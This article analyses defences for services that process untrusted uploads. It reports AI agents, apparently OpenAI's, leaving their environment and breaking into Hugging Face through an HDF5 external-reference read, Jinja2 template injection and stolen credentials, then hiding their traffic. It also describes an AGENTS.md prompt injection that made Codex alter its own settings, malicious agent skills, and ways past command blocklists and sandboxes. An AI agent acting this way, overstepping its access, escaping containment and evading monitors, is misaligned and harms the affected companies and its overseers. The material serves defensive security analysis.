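Hugging Face's address allowlist covered remote destinations but not local paths, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze.

noze describes the local paths as part of the dataset's configuration, while the HDF Group places them in the HDF5 files. The HDF Group's version fits better with Hugging Face's own description of an external raw storage read. The difference matters for defence, because a check that reads only the configuration will miss a path stored inside a data file.

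### A template evaluated as code

The second weakness did let the agents run code. It involved Jinja2, a Python library for filling in templates. A template is text with gaps. For example, a configuration might contain "{{ region }}/january.csv", which becomes "north/january.csv" when the region is north. Templates save people from repeating a long address for every file.

Jinja2 evaluates whatever is between double braces as an expression, so "{{ 2 + 3 }}" becomes 5. Expressions can also look up the properties of objects and call functions, which an attacker can sometimes use to reach Python's functions for running code. This attack is called template injection. A program can safely insert a stranger's text into its own template, but evaluating a template that the stranger wrote is dangerous.

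Hugging Face's worker evaluated a submitted template. According to noze, the template was in a reference specification for fsspec, a Python library that gives programs a common way to read files from different kinds of storage. The agents used the template after the HDF5 read had given them the worker's source code, which probably made the template flaw easier to find.

Jinja2 has a sandboxed mode that restricts what a template can do, but it is not reliable enough to justify accepting templates from untrusted users. Rapid7 describes a flaw in versions before 3.1.6 that let an attacker who controlled a template escape the sandbox and run any Python code. A dataset host rarely needs to evaluate template expressions. It can support variables by replacing a short list of permitted names with plain text, without evaluating anything.

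### Two accounts of the entry

Hugging Face has described the break-in twice, and the descriptions differ. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, says the malicious dataset ran code in two ways, through a "remote-code dataset loader" and through a template injection in a configuration. Its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the technical timeline of July 27, also gives two entry routes, but they are the template injection and the HDF5 read, which ran no code.

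The timeline is a better source than the first notice, which Hugging Face wrote within days of the attack, while it was still assessing the damage. Its investigators later reconstructed the agents' commands from logs they had retrieved from an outside machine that the agents used as a base, and matched the commands to Hugging Face's own records. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* also says that the public account changed because the evidence changed. Elastic, a security company, treats the timeline as a clarification of the first notice.

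The "remote-code dataset loader" may have been an early description of the loader that both weaknesses affected. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the timeline's summary, according to which both attacks targeted the same loader. An operator of a similar service who read only the first notice might have disabled remote code and templates but left the HDF5 read open.

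### What the agents reached

The timeline covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack, gives the exact total as 17,613. noze breaks it down by day:

| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's environment and setting up communications |
| July 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
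| July 11 | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's clusters |
| July 12 | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| July 13 | 1,130 | Taking data, trying to keep access and cleaning up |

Some of these actions happened on other companies' systems, so the total overstates how many were aimed at Hugging Face. It also doesn't measure the damage, since the HDF5 read took very few actions but exposed the worker's secrets.

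After the template injection, the agents spread mostly by using credentials. The worker ran in a pod, an isolated environment that the Kubernetes software manages on a cluster of machines. From there, the agents obtained cloud credentials through the metadata service, an internal address where a cloud machine can request them. They also stole the credential of a connector that several clusters shared. Someone had mistakenly put the connector's account in an administrators' group, so the credential gave the agents full control of several clusters.

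noze concludes that Hugging Face's defences failed on identities and not on code. That is a good description of the later stages, when a few ordinary configuration mistakes turned one compromised worker into a much larger incident. But the agents could reach those mistakes only because the worker had processed their datasets unsafely.

The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to contain challenges and solutions from the cybersecurity benchmarks ExploitGym and CyberGym. They also read an internal database and some records of searches on the dataset server. Hugging Face found no effect on other public models, datasets, packages or Spaces (small applications that users host on the site).

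The agents gained permission to change Hugging Face's source code. According to noze, investigators found no unauthorised changes, and the published software matched its expected hashes. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns against reading too much into such findings. For example, finding no bulk copying in the logs doesn't prove that no data left the network. noze notes that the timeline is the victim's own account, which no outside investigator had confirmed.

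### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through its security alerts. The July 16 notice credits this system with connecting several signals and flagging the break-in. According to noze's summary of the timeline, several tools raised alerts during the attack, but nobody gave them a high enough priority or connected them in time. Both accounts can be true if the system connected the signals only after the agents had spread. The agents were most active on a Saturday, and one of the fixes was to ensure that a serious alert reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week.

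Investigators then had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. They first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials to an outside provider.

The agents had compressed and disguised much of their traffic. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered once they could reproduce the encoding.

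Hugging Face's main lesson is that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A person could have found the same flaws, but agents can test more routes and replace failed ones faster.

### The repairs

The table combines the repairs in the July 16 notice with two later details. *When an HDF5 file points outside itself* (Heber, 2026) describes the HDF5 repair, and noze reports the change to the metadata service.

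| Problem | Hugging Face's repair |
|---|---|
| The worker followed external references in HDF5 files | Changed how its dataset-processing software handles them |
| The worker evaluated submitted templates | Closed this route to running code |
| The agents had stolen credentials | Revoked and replaced them, then began replacing others as a precaution |
| The agents controlled some machines | Removed their access and rebuilt the machines |
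| Pods could reach the metadata service | Blocked it for every pod in the cluster |
| Cluster rules were too permissive | Added guardrails and stricter rules on what a cluster will start |
| Staff did not respond to alerts in time | Improved detection and set serious alerts to page someone within minutes |

The first two repairs close the entry points. Most of the others would also limit the damage if somebody found a new flaw in the worker. That is likely enough to justify them, because the worker has to open complicated files from strangers.

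In *HDF5 Audit Report*, Heber and Pourmal (2026) note that Hugging Face says its software no longer wrongly processes external references. They found too little public evidence to judge how well the fix works, so they did not assess the service's current risk.

### Whether HDF5 was at fault

The HDF Group disputes a Black Hat security conference speaker's description of the HDF5 read as "a vulnerability in HDF5 dataset parsing". External raw storage has been a documented feature since the first version of HDF5 in November 1998, the agents' files were valid, and the library read them as intended. The HDF Group calls the incident a confused deputy problem, like the one in Semantic Kernel, because the worker read its own files on the agents' behalf.

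The HDF Group has an interest in this conclusion, but the repair supports it, because Hugging Face made the fix in its own software and updating the HDF5 library would not have helped. Hugging Face had also chosen to open strangers' files in a process that held secrets. It therefore bears most of the responsibility for the weakness.

The HDF Group still bears some responsibility. It accepts that a feature for trusted scientific work now operates in public services that take files from anyone, and that "working as designed" does not settle the matter. Developers also had no easy way to turn the feature off. Heber and Pourmal report that the maintainers of h5py, a Python package for reading HDF5 files, considered it possible but laborious to check every dataset for external storage. The maintainers recommended a sandbox for untrusted files and asked the HDF Group for a control in the library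 itself. That control was still a proposal when the audit came out on August 31. In *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident*, the HDF Group asks users which features a setting for untrusted files should block.

An earlier flaw in Keras, a library for building AI models, could expose local files through the same HDF5 feature when someone loaded a malicious model (CVE-2026-1669). Heber and Pourmal consulted the flaw's public record on May 21, seven weeks before the intrusion. Both Hugging Face and the HDF Group could have learned from that record that the feature was dangerous in software that opens strangers' files.

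OpenAI is responsible for the attack itself, though it describes its models' actions as unintended. Schneier on Security asks why the company faces no charges under US computer crime law. The legal question would make little difference to the design of a dataset host, because anyone who could submit a dataset for processing might have exploited the same weaknesses.

### Valid files that are still dangerous

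The HDF5 files would have passed most of the usual upload checks, and so would a configuration containing a malicious template. The table shows the likely results for a server that accepts both file types.

| Check | HDF5 file with an external reference | Configuration with a malicious template |
|---|---|---|
| Declared type is on the allowlist | Pass | Pass |
| Upload lands in the intended folder | Pass | Pass |
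| Contents match the declared type | Pass | Pass |
| File is well formed | Pass | Pass |
| Malware scan | Probably pass | Probably pass |
| File uses only permitted features | Refuse | Refuse |

The last check is a stricter kind of structural validation than confirming that a file is well formed. HDF5 allows external references, so a file can conform to the specification and still be unsafe. The HDF Group's *HDF5 beyond the file* separates three things that programmers often confuse: whether a program can open a file, whether the file conforms to the specification, and whether a particular service can process it safely. The service has to decide which features of the format it needs and refuse files that use any others.

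A public preview service can easily refuse external raw storage. Other HDF5 features can also lead outside the file, including virtual datasets, which assemble their contents from several sources, and links to objects in other HDF5 files. The HDF Group recommends applying the same policy to these features and to plugins, extra code that the library can load to read a file. Applications can already turn off plugin loading.

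Loading a valid file can also take too much memory. An HDF5 file may declare an array far larger than the data it contains. An array with one million rows and one million columns would need eight terabytes at eight bytes per value. Keras reserved memory for whatever size the file declared and could crash (CVE-2026-0897). A service should check the declared size against a limit before it loads anything.

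The checking program must find external references without following them, or it will read the files it is supposed to protect. Heber and Pourmal also recommend enforcing the rule again just before the library opens an external resource, in case the file or the reference's target has changed since the check.

### A strict schema for the configuration

For a configuration, the permitted features can be written as a schema, a set of rules for which fields a document may contain and which values each field may have. Consider this harmless example, which describes a small dataset about rainfall:

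```
{
  "name": "rainfall-2025",
  "format": "csv",
  "files": ["january.csv", "../february.csv"],
  "title": "Rainfall in {{ region }}",
  "loader": "custom"
}
```

This is valid JSON, so it passes a type check. It would even pass a loose schema that requires only that "files" is a list of text values and the other fields are text. A strict schema gives a different result:

| Field | Rule | Result |
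|---|---|---|
| name | Up to 60 lowercase letters, digits and hyphens | Accept |
| format | Either "csv" or "parquet" | Accept |
| files | Names of files in this upload, without slashes | Refuse, because of "../february.csv" |
| title | Plain text without double braces | Refuse, because of "{{ region }}" |
| loader | Not in the schema | Refuse |

The server should reject the whole configuration and return an error that lists the fields to correct. If it deleted the faulty parts and continued, it might process a dataset that the sender never intended.

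Programmers can easily miss the rule about unknown fields. JSON Schema, a common language for writing schemas, allows extra fields unless the schema's author forbids them. An extra field is harmless if every program ignores it, but a library later in the pipeline may act on it.

The rule for "files" addresses a problem that Hugging Face's software has had elsewhere. OSV's *CVE-2026-66007* (2026) describes a path traversal flaw in Datasets, Hugging Face's library for loading data. Some datasets include a table of file names, and the library joined each name to the dataset's folder without checking it. The record appeared on July 24 and doesn't connect the flaw to the intrusion. The names were in the dataset's metadata, so a schema that covered only the main configuration would have missed them. The library needs a canonical path check whenever it opens a file, wherever the name came from.

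The main defence is never to pass the title to a template engine as a template. The website would then display "{{ region }}" exactly as the sender typed it, which looks untidy but is harmless. The rule for "title" is only a second line of defence, because template languages use different markers and some legitimate titles contain braces.

### Workers without credentials

A schema can't anticipate every dangerous feature, and the programs that check files can have flaws, so it matters what the worker can reach when a check fails. If Hugging Face's worker had held no secrets, the HDF5 read would have exposed source code and some settings, but no tokens for other systems. Heber and Pourmal recommend that services still exposed to this attack contain the problem before processing another file, and within 24 hours at most. One of the controls they list is separating the worker from its credentials.

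The worker should have no route to the metadata service or the internal network, because code on the worker could still request credentials from the metadata service after secrets are removed from the environment variables. A separate program can hold the credentials, fetch the submitted files and pass them to the worker, then collect and store the finished preview. How strongly to isolate the worker depends on what else runs on the same machine.

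Blocking the worker's access to the wider internet would not have been enough either, because the agents sent their commands' output back through Hugging Face's own API and through datasets they controlled on the site. A worker that builds previews does not need to create or edit datasets, so it should not have permission to do so.

Even then, data can still leak through the preview, because the preview is meant to show outsiders what the worker has read. The worker should therefore be able to read only the submitted dataset and the software needed to open it.

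## What malware signatures catch and what they miss

Malware scanning would probably have missed the files in the Hugging Face and MONAI Label attacks, because it relies heavily on signatures taken from known malicious files. Many attackers reuse known malware, though, and signatures are an easy way to stop them.

### Hashes, byte patterns and rules

The simplest signature is a hash of the whole file. When analysts find a malicious file, they add its hash to a list, and a scanner checks the hash of each new file against that list. The scanner reads the file only once, and the lookup is fast even if the list has millions of entries. Two different files almost never share a hash, so a match is very strong evidence that the new file is a copy of the malicious one.

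The same property makes a hash easy to evade. These are the first characters of the SHA-256 hashes of two words that differ in a single byte:

```
hello    2cf24dba5fb0a30e
Hello    185f8db32271fe25
```

Cryptographic hashes don't show whether two files are similar. An attacker can add a space to a script, or an unused byte to the end of a program, and the file will usually run as before but have a hash that isn't on any list of known malware.

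Byte patterns tolerate such changes. An analyst looks for something that copies of the same malware have in common, such as an odd error message, and the scanner searches each file for it. YARA, a free tool that many analysts use, lets them combine patterns with conditions. Here is a rule for an invented program:

```
rule invented_example
{
    strings:
        $elf = { 7F 45 4C 46 }
        $message = "rainfall helper 1.4"
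    condition:
        $elf at 0 and $message
}
```

Suppose an analyst writes a rule that matches any file that starts with the magic bytes of a Linux program and contains a message, including a version number, from a known piece of malware. The rule doesn't match a text document that quotes the message. It still matches if an attacker renames the program or adds bytes at the end, but the attacker can evade it by rewording the message or by compressing the program so that the message appears only when the program runs. The analyst could drop the version number to catch more variants, but the rule might then match legitimate programs.

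Somebody also has to find and analyse a malicious file before a signature for it can exist. This delay is a bigger problem with AI agents, because an agent can write a new script for each target.

### Cohen's result

In the 1980s the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no program can detect every virus without error. Suppose a perfect detector existed. Somebody could write a program that runs the detector on its own code, does nothing if the detector reports a virus, and copies itself into other files if the detector reports a clean file. The detector would be wrong either way, so a perfect detector can't exist.

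For each detector, the proof constructs one program that the detector misclassifies. It doesn't show how often ordinary malware escapes, and real scanners mostly miss files for simpler reasons, such as the lack of a signature. The proof also doesn't rule out a detector that makes only one kind of error. A server that refuses all programs will never accept a virus in a program, but it will also refuse many harmless ones, which is no problem for a site that collects profile photos.

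### A test string hidden in an image

The EICAR test string is 68 harmless characters that antivirus companies have agreed to detect as a virus, so that people can test scanners without real malware. Noever and McKee (2025), in *Infecting Generative AI With Viruses*, used it to find out what chatbots do with content hidden in an image. They added the string to the end of a one-pixel JPEG, which still opened normally. They then uploaded the file to several chatbots and asked them to process it with Python.

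Another test used VirusTotal, which runs each file through dozens of antivirus products. Of 66 products, 63 flagged the plain string, but only one of 55 flagged the image.

OpenAI's GPT-4o described the upload as a single pixel. When the researchers asked, it split the file where the hidden string began and offered both parts for download. Four more antivirus products flagged the extracted part. GPT-4o also recovered the string from reversed and encoded versions. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet described the upload as a blank image and wrote a working script to split the file, but could not run it on the upload. Microsoft Copilot did not flag the string, and Grok-2 returned an error.

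The study's numbers are weaker evidence about malware detection than they seem. Under EICAR's specification, scanners should respond only when a file begins with the test string, so most of the products that did not flag the image were behaving correctly. A scanner that ignores the test string at the end of an image might still detect a real virus there.

The researchers describe the file as "potentially executed" in the chatbot's workspace, but the commands they report only displayed the extracted text and calculated its hash. They could not tell whether the companies scanned uploads in the background. Everything happened in the user's own temporary workspace. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested.

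The study shows that an agent able to run Python can turn a file that passed a scan into one that would have failed. The extracted string had an extra space at the end, so its hash differed from the standard one. If an agent can create files from an upload, the system should scan those files too, at the latest when the agent sends them somewhere else.

### An instruction file in a Downloads folder

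A coding agent often begins by reading an instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md, in the folder where its user starts it. A project's developers use this file to explain, for example, how to run their tests. In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described an instruction file that led an agent towards malware.

Forever Security's software stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing function-color, a package security researchers already knew to be malicious. The company says it blocked the installation before any code ran. Staff traced the instruction to install it to an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, where the agent was working. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes, with the harmful section near the end.

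The company then tested how such an attack could work from start to finish. It built a web page that saved a file called AGENTS.md to a visitor's Downloads folder without a click. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that the news site BleepingComputer tried the page and found that Chrome, Edge and Firefox save such files without asking by default, though they show a notification, while Brave asked for approval.

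In an isolated virtual machine, OpenAI's Codex followed the instructions in the customer's file in more than 90 percent of attempts. Most of these attempts used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the testers ran the real package once. The file also made Codex change its own settings so the attack would continue in later sessions in any folder.

For Claude Code, the testers wrote a different file, which redirected the agent's traffic to their server. The file exposed a login token in about half of the tests. The company found Claude harder to fool, but the two attacks differed too much to tell from the percentages how much harder.

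Nobody knows how the file reached the customer's computer. The tests show only that a web page could have put it there. It is also unclear what the package would have done. David says it belongs to a campaign that delivers malware to Windows, but the planted file used a macOS tool to start the installation.

The number of people exposed is also uncertain. Forever Security says about half of its customers run a coding agent inside Downloads, but each customer is a company, so one employee could be enough for it to count. The same report's summary uses "half" for companies whose employees run these assistants, without mentioning the folder. Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, points out that Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents and that nobody has independently checked its figures.

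A list of known malicious packages worked here but, like a list of hashes, it would have failed if the attacker had used a new package. The AGENTS.md file itself contained very little that a scanner could detect. An analyst could write a signature for its text, but an attacker could ask a language model to reword the text. Operating systems usually ask before running a downloaded program, but they don't warn about a text file whose instructions an agent will follow.

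Agents could ignore instruction files in Downloads, or ask the user before trusting a folder that websites can write to. Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because agents are supposed to follow these files, but that seems too generous to the developers. Until agents have such safeguards, users can avoid the problem by starting them only in folders they control.

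### What scanners find in skills marketplaces

The best measurements of malware scanning for agents come from marketplaces for skills. A skill is a bundle of written instructions, sometimes with scripts or programs, that teaches an agent a task. People publish skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on ClawHub. Other people's agents then act on the uploaded files, so ClawHub has the same problem as any server that accepts files for automatic processing.

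*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early audit by Koi Research found 341 malicious skills among 2,857. ClawHub now scans each skill in three ways. VirusTotal looks mainly for known malware in the bundled files. Static analysis searches the text and code for risky patterns without running anything. SkillSpector, from Nvidia, uses a language model to assess what the instructions and requested permissions would allow. ClawHub's own automated reviewer then combines these results with information about the publisher to give a verdict.

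Koc and colleagues, who work at Nvidia and the foundation behind OpenClaw, compared the scanners' results for 67,453 skills. The table shows how many skills each scanner flagged for each final verdict.

| Scanner | Of 206 "malicious" | Of 25,504 "suspicious" | Of 41,743 "clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 150 (73%) | 3,228 (13%) | 1,847 (4%) |
| Static analysis | 26 (13%) | 3,053 (12%) | 1,355 (3%) |
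| SkillSpector | 14 (7%) | 19,209 (75%) | 13,633 (33%) |

VirusTotal did best on the skills that ClawHub judged malicious, many of which contained harmful programs. SkillSpector did best on those with unclear or excessive powers, which may be legitimate. Of the 206 malicious skills, 50 were not flagged by any scanner, and the reviewer relied on other information for those.

The 73 percent is not a reliable detection rate. The reviewer, usually GPT-5.5, had VirusTotal's result before reaching its verdict, so some of the agreement may come from the reviewer following VirusTotal. The 206 also exclude any malware that both missed.

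*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) used human judgement instead. Two reviewers examined 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results and discussed their disagreements. Xiong and Zhang then weighted the results to represent a pool of 276 skills. Sensitivity is the share of skills needing attention that a scanner flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that the reviewers agreed with.

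| Scanner | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 67% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% |
| Static analysis | 22% | 75% |

The reviewers flagged any definite concern that deserved a person's attention, including privacy and financial risks. VirusTotal's 25 percent is therefore based on many skills that contain no malware, and it could do much better on known malicious programs. The sample also included only skills whose files exactly matched an archive from March, so the rates may not hold for the whole marketplace. Even so, a clean result was weak reassurance, because the reviewers found a concern in about 24 percent of the skills that no scanner had flagged.

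Flag rates have also varied greatly. *Context Matters* (March 2026) reports that VirusTotal flagged 36 percent of 12,213 ClawHub skills. In the May data that Koc and colleagues used, it flagged about 8 percent. The marketplace had grown by then, and VirusTotal or ClawHub may have changed how it assessed skills. Either way, a threshold chosen for one month's uploads may not work for later ones.

The TrojanPony campaign shows how malware can get through several scans. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that the firm AIR Security found copies of popular skills that install a password stealer. Each copy includes a renamed but genuine, digitally signed updater for the text editor Notepad++. When the updater starts, it loads the attacker's code from a library file beside it. A scanner that checks the updater's hash or digital signature will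 correctly identify it as legitimate. To detect the malware, the scanner has to examine the library as well, or run the whole bundle and observe what happens.

On November 26, AIR counted 487 public code repositories that still contained the malware, including 413 copies of other repositories. Zahn also reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that one of the skills remained on the marketplace skills.sh after passing three security scans.

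*A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) describes an earlier test by AIR, in which a fake skill got past scanners from Cisco and Nvidia and, by AIR's count, reached 26,000 agents. The skill was harmless, so the scanners had no malware to find. The test is better evidence of how widely people will install a skill from a stranger than of how well scanners detect malware.

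Attackers can also wait until a skill has passed a scan before adding malicious code. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports on research by Zenity Labs, which found attackers cloning skills and later adding code to steal credentials. A marketplace therefore has to scan every update. It should also rescan old files when new signatures arrive, because these may match files that earlier signatures missed. Some malicious skills also hide instructions from reviewers, according to VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), part of a study of 35,878 skills.

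### Blocklists for code and commands

A list of malware signatures is a kind of blocklist. Developers of AI agents have also used blocklists to check code and commands before running them, with similar results.

One example is CVE-2026-26030, the other Semantic Kernel flaw that Microsoft disclosed in 2026. Microsoft demonstrated it with an agent that finds hotels. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model called a search function with "Paris" as the city. The framework inserted that word into a line of Python and evaluated it, so code placed in the city name could run on the agent's machine.

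The developers had tried to prevent this by rejecting code that contained names from a list of dangerous functions and running the rest without Python's built-in functions. Microsoft's researchers still reached a dangerous function by a route that needed neither the listed names nor the built-in functions. Python has so many such routes that nobody is likely to list them all.

The fix uses allowlists, so the filter may now contain only simple operations such as comparisons and arithmetic, a few safe functions, and the name of the record being checked. The developers kept a blocklist as an extra layer. It would be simpler to compare the city with each record as ordinary text and never turn it into code.

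Flowise, a tool for building AI workflows, had a similar weakness in a feature that answers questions about tables. The model writes Python code to analyse the table, and Flowise checks the code against a blocklist before running it. BugsToday's *Flowise Turns Prompt Injection Into RCE. The CSV Agent Is the Weapon* (2026) describes how an attacker without an account could get the model to write harmful code that passed the check and ran on the server without a proper sandbox. The flaw, CVE-2026-70477, has a severity score of 9.8, and version 3.1.3 fixes it.

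Filters for shell commands can also miss harmful commands because a shell interprets a command's text before running it. The shell can replace variables with their values, join pieces of text and run one command inside another, so the command that runs may look quite different from the text the filter examined. Similarly, a filter that blocks the text "10" will accept "5 + 5", even though the sum is 10.

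The security firm Adversa AI tested 11 open-source agents for shell injection and got past the command filters of 10, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026). Some agents split each command into its parts before checking it, which stopped some methods but not all. Only Continue, a coding agent that evaluates each command in several ways, blocked every method Adversa tried. An attacker may still find one that Adversa didn't test.

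An allowlist of program names would not be enough on its own, because some ordinary utilities have destructive options. The agent's developer can instead offer specific actions, such as "list this folder", and have the application start the program directly with fixed options and no shell. Coding agents often need more freedom than that, which is a good reason to run them in a sandbox.

### Detecting what a program does

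Behaviour-based detection flags what a process does, regardless of what the file contains. A program that converts images normally has no reason to open a command line. If it does so after reading an upload, something has probably gone wrong, even if nobody has seen the file before.

Microsoft published two searches for signs that somebody had exploited Semantic Kernel. Each checks the last 30 days of a company's records for an agent process that started any program on a list. The longer list has 21 programs, including command-line shells, download tools and utilities that show who is logged in. An agent that only looks up hotels should rarely start any of them.

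These searches identify the agent by looking for terms such as "semantic kernel" in the command that started it, and in one search also in its folder path, so they may miss an application with a different name. The programs they list are all Windows files. Code that runs entirely inside the agent's process starts no other program, so it doesn't appear in the results. The list of programs is another blocklist, though it is harder to evade than a list of hashes because the attacker has to work without common tools.

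The searches are for investigating attacks after they happen. Microsoft advises companies to search the whole period when they ran a vulnerable version, which may be much longer than the 30 days covered by the published searches.

Elastic applied the same idea to the intrusion at Hugging Face, matching its detection rules to the stages described in public reports. In the table below, the middle column summarises the matches and the last column gives reasons why a rule might not raise an alert.

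| What the agents did | Behaviour to look for | Why it could be missed |
|---|---|---|
| Ran code through a template | A worker starts a shell or download tool | The code may stay inside the worker's process |
| Collected credentials | A process searches for secrets or opens credential files | The HDF5 library read the secrets as part of loading a dataset |
| Used the credentials | Requests come from a new address, or read many secrets quickly | The requests carry a valid identity |
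| Sent data and received commands | A process contacts an unusual address | The agents used popular public services and Hugging Face's own site |

Elastic sells these rules and does not claim that they cover everything the agents tried. It used mock data to replay the attack through its alert-sorting tool. The mapping helps a company find attack stages it doesn't monitor, but it doesn't show that the rules would have stopped this intrusion.

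AI agents also make normal behaviour harder to define. A coding agent routinely opens shells, installs packages and downloads files, so a rule that flags each of these will produce many false alarms. Elastic recommends relaxing rules for routine actions but keeping alerts for more serious ones, such as reading stored passwords or contacting an unfamiliar site. It advises against exempting the agent entirely.

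Elastic's list includes rules for an unusual process that changes an agent's settings and for an agent that starts with its safeguards off. The AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder contained instructions for Codex to change its settings and to start an agent with its safeguards off. The rule about settings might have missed the change, because Codex may not count as an unusual process when it edits its own settings.

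Some signs may reveal that an attacker is an AI agent. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack noticed that the attacker repeated commands that had already succeeded and followed skilled steps with malformed ones. Elastic suggests using these signs to help interpret other alerts, not to block activity by themselves. That caution makes sense because a legitimate agent can make the same mistakes.

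Behaviour-based detection usually raises an alert only after the attacker's code has started, and somebody then has to act on the alert. Hugging Face's staff did not do so in time. Stopping the process automatically is faster. This suits a worker that builds dataset previews, because the worker never needs a shell and a mistaken block loses only one preview. Automatic stopping would often interrupt a coding agent's legitimate work.

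### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if malicious files are rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 uploads, of which 100 are malicious. Its scanner detects 90 percent of the malicious files and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones:

- Malicious files flagged: 100 × 0.9 = 90
- Harmless files flagged: 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Total alerts: about 1,090

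Only 90 of the 1,090 alerts, or about 8 percent, are for malicious files, and the scanner misses another 10 malicious files. At ten minutes per alert, a person would need about 180 hours to check them all.

In general, if p is the share of uploads that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are genuine is p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f). Perfect detection in this example would raise it only to about 9 percent. Reducing false alarms helps much more:

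| False-alarm rate | False alerts | Share of alerts that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90% |

A scanner's precision depends just as much on the share of uploads that are malicious. In Koi Research's early audit of ClawHub, about 12 percent of the skills were malicious. At that rate, more than 99 percent of the alerts from the scanner in the example would be correct. A vendor that tests its product on a collection full of malware can therefore report much higher precision than a customer with ordinary uploads will get.

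Xiong and Zhang found that VirusTotal flagged about 15 percent of the skills that human reviewers considered acceptable. Precision still reached 51 percent because the reviewers had concerns about a large share of the pool, roughly 39 percent judging by the published rates. If VirusTotal flagged good and bad files at the same rates in a million uploads with 100 bad ones, about 25 of its 155,000 alerts would be correct. This example shows the risk of applying a figure from one setting to another. It is not a forecast, because photographs and invoices are unlikely to trigger as many false alarms as skills do.

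A second check can reduce the false alarms. If it detects 90 percent of malicious files, wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones and makes its errors independently of the scanner, applying it to the 1,090 alerts leaves 81 true alerts and about 10 false ones, but misses nine more malicious files. Scanners may also look for different things, and requiring them to agree would then discard too many alerts. Koc and colleagues found that 82 percent of flagged skills on ClawHub were flagged by only one scanner. It is therefore safer to use the second check to decide which alerts to examine first than to dismiss the ones it doesn't confirm.

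How a service responds should depend on the kind of match. An exact hash match is so rarely wrong that the server can refuse the file without human review. If a file only matches a broad pattern or is flagged by a language model, the server should usually hold it until somebody examines it. Where senders can easily export a file again in a simpler format, the server can refuse uncertain files automatically. Each of the thousand false alarms in the example would then be a small inconvenience to a sender, and an analyst wouldn't have to spend a month reviewing them.

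## Two IBM penetration tests and the design of a sandbox

Scanners miss some harmful files, and behaviour-based alerts often come after an attacker's code has started. A service that opens strangers' files therefore also has to limit what that code can reach. In 2025, a team at IBM Research attacked two proprietary agent systems that limited this poorly. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes both tests without naming the products.

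Both products ran their agents in containers. A container packages a program with the files it needs and separates it from other programs on the same machine. It is a common form of sandbox, but how well it isolates the program depends on its settings.

### A GitHub assistant that could run commands

One product was an assistant that helped developers find and fix bugs in code on GitHub. When a developer added a special tag to an issue (a bug report or request on a project's page), the assistant copied the project's repository to its own server, read the issue and its comments, and suggested a fix. It could also write the new code for a developer to approve.

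The team considered two possible attackers, a contributor and an owner. A contributor could read a project and open issues but not change its files, and had to rely on an owner to tag the malicious issue. An owner could tag issues and add files. Owners were a threat because they might use the assistant to attack its server or reach other people's private repositories.

Either attacker could write an issue that made the assistant run commands on its server. An owner also had an easier method. They could add a script to the repository, which the assistant would copy to its server as part of the job, and then write an issue telling the assistant to run it. This closely resembles a file upload attack, because the copying wrote the script to the server and the assistant's terminal tool triggered it.

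The assistant posted detailed comments even when an injection failed, which helped attackers refine their instructions. Anyone could practise on their own repository before attacking a more valuable one.

Once the researchers had code running, the container did little to restrict it. The container allowed outbound connections, so they opened a reverse shell, which gave them a command line in the container from a machine they controlled. The container could also reach cloud storage that held copies of other repositories registered with the assistant, so a malicious issue in one project could expose code from others.

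The team had the assistant's source code and attacked a copy of the assistant in an isolated test environment. They say the code saved time but that a determined attacker could have managed without it.

### A platform where users wrote their own tools

The other product let users build chatbot agents from a library of tools and publish them. The assumed attacker was an ordinary user with permission to design agents. Such a user could always publish a malicious agent, so the team left that attack out and looked for ways to reach the platform's own systems from an agent.

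Two tools ran Python on the platform's servers. The first was a Python interpreter, which ran code that the model wrote. When the researchers asked for a program that would give an outside machine control of the server, the model generated a note that the code might be unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. The second was a custom tool builder, where users supplied the code and a debugging page ran it without involving the model.

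The product was designed partly to run users' code, so the container had to isolate that code from everything else. But the container allowed unrestricted outbound traffic, put few limits on system calls, and had access to sensitive resources on the host. It also contained root certificates, the addresses of internal services and other details of the company's systems. The addresses were probably more useful to an attacker than the root certificates, which are normally public unless their private keys accompany them.

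Some data outlasted the container that created it, and later containers could read it. One user might therefore find files from another user's session, and an attacker could presumably leave a file for a later session to open.

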